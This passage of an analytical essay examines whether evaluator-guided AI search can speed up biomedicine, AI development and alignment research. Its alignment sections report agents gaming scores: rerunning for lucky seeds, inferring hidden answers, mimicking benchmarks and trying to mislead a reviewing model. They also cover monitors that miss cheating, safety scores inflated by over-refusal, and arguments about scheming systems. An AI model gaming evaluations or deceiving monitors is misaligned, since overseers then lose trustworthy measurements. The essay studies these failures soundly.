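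Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a review written with several colleagues, sets out what would have to change. In biomedicine each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, so an AI system needs abilities that AlphaEvolve can do without:

- It has to pursue a line of reasoning for days to months, since that is how long the answers take.
- It has to learn from a few late and noisy results, whereas AlphaEvolve gets thousands of scores.
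- It has to combine several kinds of evidence, from calculations, laboratory experiments and clinics.
- It has to keep a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it.

The record matters because a failed experiment can have many explanations. If a drug doesn't kill cancer cells, the drug may be ineffective, the dose may have been too low, or the cells may have been unhealthy. A single score of zero wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, so the search could abandon a good idea. Zitnik would have scientists choose the experiments and AI continually review the hypotheses as results come in.

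Zitnik considers the evidence for closed loops in biomedicine still largely anecdotal. Laboratories have confirmed several hypotheses from AI systems, but that doesn't show that the systems then used the results to produce better hypotheses. The Ginkgo trial completed that cycle several times, with tests that were much faster and easier to interpret than most in medicine.

### What better selection is worth

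The bottleneck argument has an obvious reply. If AI helps people choose what to test, each experiment is worth more, even if the number of experiments stays the same. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 tests a year. Each test confirms 80% of the true hypotheses it is given, and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. The results then depend on how many of the chosen hypotheses are true:

| True hypotheses among the 100 | Correctly confirmed | Wrongly confirmed | Chance that a confirmed one is true |
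|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| 30 | 24 | 7 | 77% |

Raising the number of true hypotheses among those tested from 10 to 30 triples the number of real discoveries without any extra tests. With the original selection, the laboratory would need 300 tests to make as many. Positive results also become more trustworthy, so the laboratory wastes less time following up false positives.

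An improvement of roughly this kind may already have happened in protein design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a trial in which Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 15 targets. Outside laboratories tested the designs. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs worked, or 27%, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field.

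That comparison is not controlled, since other teams worked on other targets, and easier targets would also raise the rate. Claude also used design tools that specialists had already built. Still, outside laboratories measured the successes, so this is much better evidence than a model's rating of its own designs.

The same reasoning applies to time. Suppose a project needs three months of thinking and nine months of tests. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take nine months, which is only a third faster. If AI also halved the number of tests by choosing them better, and the tests had to run one after another, the project would take four and a half months. So the bottleneck argument is right that more ideas alone achieve little, but better choices could help more than it implies.

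But better selection at one stage may not improve results at the next. Finding a binder is only an early step towards a drug. If a company can afford to test only five binders in animals each year, having 27 to choose from instead of 12 helps only if it can predict which ones will do well in animals. Such predictions are often poor, as Si and colleagues found with experts' scores for untested research ideas.

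A higher hit rate can also come from asking easier questions. In the Google and MIT survey, about half of the researchers said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Suppose safe hypotheses succeed 30% of the time and ambitious ones 10%, but an ambitious success is worth five times as much. A hundred safe tests then yield 30 units of value, and a hundred ambitious ones yield 50. A laboratory that scored its AI by hit rate alone would choose the safe hypotheses.

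## AI research and development: which parts have a score

AI research runs on computers, and a program can read the results, so evaluator-guided search ought to do better here than in a laboratory. But companies want a better full-size model, and finding out whether a change produces one takes a long and very expensive training run. How soon a score arrives depends on the work:

| Work | Source of the score | How soon it arrives |
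|---|---|---|
| Speed up a calculation on a chip | Timing it | Almost at once |
| Improve the code that trains a model | The error of a small model trained with it | Minutes to hours |
| Find out whether the improvement holds in a full-size model | A full training run | Weeks or months |
| Choose which question to pursue | None, except how the research turns out | Perhaps years |

### Faster kernels

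A chip multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve the rule that chooses tile sizes for a Gemini training kernel. The evaluator timed the kernel on Google's AI chips, so the score was a direct measurement. The rule did not affect the arithmetic, so a bad one could only make the kernel slow. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half for the search and held out the other half for testing.

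The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Finding it took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering. Google now uses the rule in production.

A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that cuts total training time by 1%, the kernel originally took up about 5% of the total, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Saving 1% of a training run on Gemini's scale is still worth a lot of money, but a search has to improve many such parts before the whole process becomes much faster.

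AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for a central calculation in language models, by 32% for one widely used model. Here the search edited the code itself, so it could have introduced errors. The evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. This test can miss rare errors, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate so far and say that the feedback loop, in which AlphaEvolve improves the models that power the next version of AlphaEvolve, takes months.

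### Ten-minute training runs

Scoring takes longer in searches over training code. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared several search methods on code that trains a language model with about 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It measured quality in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Each candidate trained for up to ten minutes on one chip, and a search could try 100 candidates, which takes about 17 hours.

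The nine goals included the smallest model and the shortest training time. Candidates also had to score below 1.05 bits per byte, a limit slightly looser than the starting program's score. With Claude Opus 5 generating the changes, the best searches cut the model from 50.3 million parameters to 13.2 million and the time needed to reach the required quality from 600 seconds to 210. Plain hill-climbing from a single program came second overall with both language models tested, ahead of several much more elaborate systems.

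The searches produced models that only just met the quality limit. In one comparison, hill-climbing produced a model with 18.9 million parameters and 1.0497 bits per byte. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 2.0, it produced one with 0.7 million parameters and 1.9963 bits per byte. Anyone setting such a limit should therefore choose a quality they would accept in the final product. Every candidate ran with the same random seed, so a program that only just passed might fail with a different seed.

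In a more important test, Chen and colleagues retrained six of the winning programs for 60 minutes to see whether the gains lasted. After 30 minutes, all six were well ahead, having needed 28–43% less time, data or training steps than the starting program to reach the same quality. By 60 minutes, the starting program had overtaken all six. It had reached 0.9295 bits per byte (lower is better), while the six winners were between 0.9365 and 0.9765.

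Much of the reversal came from the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. In two of the programs that Chen and colleagues examined, the rate had fallen to zero or nearly zero before the half-hour mark. That suits a short run, but the model learns very little afterwards. A schedule designed for longer runs might restore some of the advantage.

The ideas behind the winners held up better than the programs. Chen and colleagues collected them into a library and started a new search that used one-hour training runs and aimed for quality. The resulting program reached 0.9112 bits per byte at the original model size, and its training loss (its prediction error on the training text) was 2.8% lower for the same amount of computing. The gain is real, but the search optimised for one-hour runs, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a run of a day or a month.

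*AutoData* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about larger scales. It describes a search for rules that select training data, using a small GPT-2 model to test them. Within a few hundred steps, the search found rules that beat human-designed ones, and the advantage carried over to several model sizes.

Another way to avoid expensive runs is to predict their results. In a pilot in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models answered 50 questions about training runs. Without the results of related runs, one model's average error rose by a quarter and the other's doubled. Predictions are therefore likely to be least reliable for the unusual changes that a search tends to find.

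Even a full run's training loss is a proxy for the finished model's ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. But he points out that loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems and write code. A search that lowers the loss therefore optimises only pretraining.

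### Why easily checked software is ahead

Models can often check their software engineering (SWE) work quickly. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that this has made them much better at such tasks. He compares models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. For tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he estimated that the models available in March 2026 had a horizon of between a month and several years. That was about 20 times their horizon on the standard software tasks of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He had expected a factor of four. At 90% reliability, the horizon was much shorter.

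According to this argument, easy checking helps in two ways. During training, the developer can reward correct work automatically. Later, while the model is doing a task, it can write tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat, so it can recover from most mistakes. Greenblatt thinks this second advantage, hill-climbing, makes the bigger difference. Performance seems to be much worse on tasks that only the developer can check, during training, than on tasks the model can check itself. The further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems much smaller. This is an impression, not a measurement, but if it is right, people who build a good score for a new problem could benefit from it with an existing model.

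Greenblatt also ran his own trials, in which the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. On a hard AI research task, which was also easy to check, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It mostly made small adjustments, had trouble finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent a lot of time waiting for runs to finish. The trials used models from early 2026, and current ones are much stronger. Still, results were easy to check in both cases, so the difference suggests that a good way to score results doesn't make up for a shortage of ideas.

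Greenblatt thinks only some AI research is easy to check, such as writing a fast version of a precisely described experiment, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a good benchmark. He is unsure about collecting data and building the practice tasks that models train on, because a flawed practice task can be hard to recognise. Most other research needs either expensive experiments or good judgement. He therefore expects very strong performance on the checkable parts to speed up AI research moderately before something else becomes the bottleneck. But he thinks much current progress comes from fairly routine research, where fast engineers with mediocre judgement would help a lot.

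One reply in the comments offers another explanation for the long time horizons, which is that many of these projects are easy to split up. To copy an existing program, someone can pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, fix the problem and hand over to the next person. A huge team could finish the project this way even if nobody stayed for more than a few days. On this view, the models' real horizon is closer to days or a week, and further training on checkable tasks will help less with work that can't be divided.

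Greenblatt mostly agreed but replied that AI with a time horizon of only a week could still speed up AI research a lot if people can divide the research and put far more labour into it. The design of a score depends on which explanation is right. If checking matters more, a good score should help with almost any problem. If splitting matters more, the score also has to reward each small step, and a training method whose five parts work only in combination will remain hard to find. Greenblatt also predicted that code written this way will be full of mistakes in the parts the tests don't cover.

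### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

There is good evidence for that prediction. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, and it accepts a solution if the code passes the tests. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), METR found that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would have rejected almost half of the solutions that passed. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read or maintain.

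Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a later version of the benchmark, and found that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value.

Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to measure more directly what maintainers want. It grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it (accept it into the project). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison published in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This score doesn't show whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments has narrowed since METR's comparison, because the tasks are different.

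A score that is too lenient can still guide a search if better code scores higher. But a pass-or-fail test gives every passing solution the same score, so the search can't favor the ones that maintainers would accept. Someone searching over real software could use tests to filter out broken code, then have the rest ranked by people or by an automated judge whose verdicts have been compared with people's.

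### Improving the evaluator during the search

In their Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues let the evaluator improve during the search, along with the agents. The system belongs to the same family as the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. They made this change because their long searches with a fixed evaluator stalled when all the agents eventually scored about the same.

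This raises an obvious problem: if the evaluator can change, the search could drift towards one that simply gives high scores. Iacob and colleagues guard against this as follows:

1. The evaluator stays fixed until the next checkpoint, so all the agents face the same standard.
2. At the checkpoint, the current evaluator competes with new ones that the search has produced. Each has to judge a fixed set of real examples whose right answers are known.
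3. A challenger wins only if a deliberately cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher. In a tie, the current evaluator stays.
4. If a challenger wins, the system deletes every score that the old evaluator gave and has the new one score agents again.

When the team kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking, so deleting them was essential. But deleting scores means repeating evaluations, so the evaluator can change only at checkpoints, each after twice as many evaluations as the one before. In a run of 1,000 evaluations, checkpoints at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 would require at most 1,023 repeats, while allowing a change after every evaluation could require about 500,000.

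On coding tasks, which already had tests, the evolving evaluator was a reviewer that read the code. This took much less compute than running an agent through a whole task, and the search reached a higher pass rate than the best earlier method, which used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens. Writing research papers has no such tests. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of papers by an agent from the new system, compared with 21.8% for an agent from a fixed-evaluator search of similar length. A search five times as long raised the figure only to 40.5%.

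The paper-writing result is the most relevant to problems without a score, but it is also the hardest to interpret because all four reviewers were AI systems, and one came from the same search. Acceptance rates for the best writer ranged from 5% to 86% depending on the reviewer, so at least some of the reviewers must be poor predictors of what a human expert would accept. Iacob and colleagues also found that AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. They reduced this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted.

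Results on mathematical proofs were weaker. The best evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-designed system, but it earned full marks on fewer problems than the hand-designed system (48.3% against 55%).

So this system's judgments ultimately rest on the fixed set of real examples. People still have to supply these examples, and the evaluator can't reliably improve on anything the examples don't measure, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge. Because every checkpoint uses the same examples, an evaluator could also win by luck, though the cautious comparison and the small number of checkpoints make this less likely. It would be hard to assemble a large set of AI safety research ideas with known outcomes.

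### Does a lack of visible progress mean slow progress?

Models are much less impressive at original research than at writing software that can be checked, and some researchers conclude that AI systems capable of useful research are a long way off. In August 2026, one researcher challenged this conclusion with a small experiment. Twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each made three attempts to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the original experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows, and a judge shown only a few pixels picks the winner.

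The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version, and the number that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 still failed, so judging attempts only as right or wrong made the ability seem to appear suddenly. Some of the later failures were nearly correct. One kind of error was a missing minus sign, which turned the two opponents into partners. The earliest attempts were so bad that a checklist would hardly have distinguished between them, so the task might have looked impossible to score.

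This is a fair warning against judging progress by whether the output is usable yet, but it is weak evidence that models are making hidden progress on original research. It covers one task, which current models can do, and earlier models will show partial progress on any task chosen that way. The 14 requirements also came from a published experiment, and nobody can write such a list for a discovery that hasn't been made.

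Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly by asking Claude to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is evidence of improvement, but difficult points aren't typical of research sessions, and choosing the next step is easier than choosing a question worth months of work.

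### How much faster is AI research going?

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published figures that seem to conflict:

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
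| Google DeepMind | Share of code changes handed entirely to an AI agent | 7.5% (April 2026) | 11.9% (September 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Monthly rise in an index of 92 tests of Gemini | 0.091 (before April 2026) | 0.118 (since then) |

The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on internal messages and documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and found no area where Claude worked without people.

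The 26% figure is Claude's share of the work and doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did that share instantly and had no effect on the rest, all the work together would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does and experiments take time no matter who designs them.

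*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes an October report in which Google DeepMind found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than three quarters of the company's production code, but people still had to revise about 88% of changes and were essential for choosing directions and designing experiments. The index of Gemini's abilities had been rising about 30% faster since April, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is compatible with either no speed-up or a fairly large one. Google attributed the strong results of its newest model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, to more investment and computing power.

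In an interview with the Financial Times at the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited its faster releases to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop its successors. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) summarises the interview. Google had released more models since the October report, so the situation may have changed. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes, and a chief executive has reasons to describe progress favourably. The October report is better evidence, despite its small survey.

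METR, an outside organization, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). AI assistance may be only one cause. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

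Even a good measure of how much faster people work would leave the effect on AI progress uncertain, because estimates of how the two are related differ widely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. Anthropic's own estimate implied about 40 times as fast.

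### Would automated AI research produce general ability?

Suppose AI does take over AI research. Many people expect it to become superhuman at almost everything soon afterwards. Tom Reed calls what would really happen a "Goodhart Singularity", in which an isolated AI keeps raising its benchmark scores without getting much better at anything outside the company. Reed argues in steps:

1. AI systems become good at what they can practise.
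2. For most work, companies lack the material to practise on. The internet holds the code that programmers wrote, but for running a business or negotiating a treaty it mostly holds descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because the AI has no way to check whether a simulation is accurate. Some of the information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until people act.
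5. Broad ability will therefore come mainly from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

The fourth step raises the checking problem again, because an AI system that designs its successor's training needs a score for each skill the training is meant to improve.

The first step is the weakest. People become good at new jobs partly by using what they learned elsewhere, and AI might do the same if trained on enough varied problems. Reed's main evidence against this is that current models are much better at some tasks than others, and that developers still build practice tasks to fix one weakness at a time. But this evidence is about today's methods, and the purpose of automated AI research would be to find better ones. Reed replies that the AI would need varied real problems to tell whether a new learning method was better. Such problems are scarce in some fields but plentiful in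 mathematics and software, though nobody knows how well a method that learns quickly there would work elsewhere.

Greenblatt expects much faster progress than Reed does but agrees with part of this. He thinks good judgement doesn't currently transfer well between fields, and that it improves more slowly than models' ability to carry out long tasks.

Reed's argument also applies most strongly to a company that uses its AI only internally. Companies that sell their models, or connect them to laboratories as OpenAI did with Ginkgo, can get some of the missing feedback. Even if Reed is right about general ability, much of the work in AI research can be scored quickly, so the field could speed up considerably while progress in other fields still depends on slower real-world tests.

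## Alignment research: two trials and the case against relying on them

Much of AI research is scored because companies want models that do better on things they can measure. Alignment researchers want models to behave well even where nobody is measuring, which is much harder to score. In 2026, Anthropic gave teams of Claude agents two parts of alignment research that a computer can score, and the agents scored higher than human researchers in both trials. But four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could leave people wrongly confident that a dangerous system is safe.

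### A score for supervising a stronger model

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) proposed a way to study this problem with today's models. In *weak-to-strong supervision*, a weak model takes the place of the people and labels examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels, mistakes included. If the stronger model already knows a lot about the task, it can learn what the labels are meant to show without copying all the errors.

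Burns and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak)/(ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak model's accuracy, "result" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80%, and the result is 79.4%. The PGR is then (79.4 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.97. The PGR is 0 if the strong model ends up no more accurate than the weak model, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

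When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. A training method that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a task close to what companies need for training their models.

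### Nine agents and 800 hours

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) reports a trial in which nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, small enough for each training run to take less than two hours. The main task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23.

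Each agent could write code and train models in its own workspace. The agent sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. The agents posted their findings in a shared forum and could copy each other's code. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

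One of their simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments, and reached 0.68. A more elaborate method, which estimated how likely the teacher was to be right about each example and used the student's guesses to correct the labels, reached 0.78.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the agents did. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test questions were not held out, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were selecting methods on them. The human baseline was also modest, since two people tuned existing methods for a week and did not try to invent new ones.

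Better evidence comes from tasks that the agents had not searched on. The team applied two of the methods to judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions without training, which were much less accurate for code.

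The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the only test at full scale. The method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it was the label-correcting method, which had reached 0.78. So the production result doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would have failed too. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking the model for its own guesses was too crude.

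### How the agents gamed the score

The team had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces and tried to remove patterns that would give the answers away. The agents gamed the score anyway, in several ways:

- They found regularities in the data that predicted the right answer, so that neither the teacher's labels nor the student's knowledge mattered.
- They repeated training with different random settings and kept the luckiest result.
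- They worked out some hidden answers from how the score changed between submissions.
- On the programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked.

None of the researchers had predicted any of this, and when they fixed one loophole the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extreme, around ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

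The team had built three datasets but let the agents search on only one, because on mathematics and code the agents kept finding shortcuts around the problem. Testing on harder questions or questions from another source is a common safeguard, but some of the shortcuts passed it because the new questions had the same regularities. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely different datasets.

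### Why the agents chose their own next step

During development, Wen and colleagues tried selecting research ideas by their scores, much as AlphaEvolve selects programs, but preferred to let each agent decide what to do next. Evolutionary selection uses only an idea's final score, so it may abandon a promising approach that scores very badly because a training setting caused numerical instability. An agent can read the training log, find and correct the setting, and try again.

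In development runs, agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. Without one, they often ran a small experiment to check an assumption before starting a full training run. These runs were not a controlled comparison, so the findings are suggestive at best.

Complete freedom also hurt the agents' results. Without different starting suggestions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human baseline instead of more than four times. An evolutionary database exists partly to prevent this loss of variety. In practice, an evaluator should return logs and error messages along with the score, at least when an agent can use them.

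### Ten failures with benchmarks

Anthropic's second trial, in August 2026, dealt with failures already familiar in today's models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing). For each failure, they picked a small open model with plenty of room for improvement, and five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the problem for up to 48 hours. To try an idea, an agent wrote a program that trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model.

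Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated

share closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. It then combined the shares by their geometric mean, which means multiplying n shares together and taking the nth root. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero because the product is zero. Shares of 80%, 80% and 1% give only 19%, while 50% on all three gives 50%. An agent therefore couldn't make up for ignoring one benchmark by excelling at the others.

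Other rules blocked easy ways to get a high score. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and another Claude model read their code before each run. The agents also had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not work out the hidden answers as the April agents had.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents a scenario and tries over several turns to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge grades the worst of it. The audit is the most independent of these tests, because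 the team had already used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

The agents were supposed to leave the models' other abilities intact, but the check for this was weak. It used only 200 prompts, too few to distinguish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. Instruction-following got worse for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and each drop was within the margin of error. But ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance, so the fixes probably made the models somewhat less useful.

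### One benchmark was not enough

To see whether the agents needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues had one team work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On the two other prompt-injection benchmarks from the main trial, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

In a repeat of the experiment, three teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks a team had not used was close to zero. Scoring on a single benchmark also rewarded models for refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Methods that did this were rejected, though they scored much higher than the accepted methods on two of the three benchmarks. One trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the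 minimum was 58%.

Several benchmarks worked better, but only up to a point. For two failures, the team ranked the accepted methods by benchmark score and audited four from different places in the ranking. In the audit, 10 is worst and 1 is best:

| Place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
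| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in audit results came in the lower half of benchmark scores. Above that, higher benchmark scores brought little or no further gain. The benchmarks may have held no more useful information, or the small models may have been near their limit. With four methods per failure, a slow but real improvement would also be easy to miss. Someone running such a search could save effort by auditing a few methods along the way and stopping when the audit results no longer improve.

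The team also ran week-long searches on two larger models, this time using Petri itself to score submissions on ten kinds of harm combined. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48.02, but it failed the team's check for excessive refusals. The best accepted submission got 21.61. Without the refusal check, the search would have produced a model that looked much safer largely because it refused more often.

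### The human comparison and the cheating

Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per method. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

The humans never saw a result, however, so they couldn't correct their ideas. Some of those ideas scored zero because the trained model failed the check on general ability, which a second attempt might have fixed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average, but the best human idea came much closer to the agents' result than the average did. It used the same central method as the agents' best idea, training the model on its own honest answers so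 that it would give them under pressure too.

Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reason to divide the work, with agents searching for promising methods and people refining them. The difference in price supports this, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, and a researcher cost $150. In a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

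Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data to resemble a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. Some runs involved more than one of these. None of the methods the team reported came from the excluded runs.

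The 2.4% figure includes only cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and it relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they often stated their intentions. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the scoring without getting caught.

### The argument against relying on such results

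Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next generation safe. At each stage, people and agents produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden aim. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. They argue that the assessment could still be disastrously wrong:

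1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced system is aligned, so researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests.
2. Judging what the proxies show is a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, which they define as one that has no clear criteria for success and that human judges get systematically wrong.
3. The pieces of evidence share errors, so a large body of research can be much weaker than it looks.
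4. In most fields, later results expose such mistakes. In alignment, people may discover the mistake only after they have deployed a dangerous system.

Agents would therefore have to do the fuzzy work well the first time. People can't simply train them to do this by approving good answers, because people also approve wrong answers on these tasks.

### Can anyone measure alignment itself?

Nobody can responsibly release a powerful system to see whether it causes harm, so researchers study weaker models or artificial situations. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the powerful system in real use.

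Both trials fit this description. The PGR can be calculated only on tasks where someone already has the correct labels. Chen and colleagues state that the August benchmarks and audits are also proxies, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They wrote in the version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the paper, they refer more cautiously to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks, inspected samples from each and decided how much damage to other abilities was acceptable.

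The claim is much less convincing for ordinary failures. If a fix for sycophancy doesn't work, the company can see this in how the model behaves with real users, and the harm will usually be tolerable. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with scheming by very capable systems, so their argument gives little reason to avoid automated work on the faults in the August trial, though it is a reason not to treat success there as evidence about scheming. The title of Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) omits "well-characterized", which blurs the distinction between those faults and scheming.

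### Do people misjudge what the proxies show?

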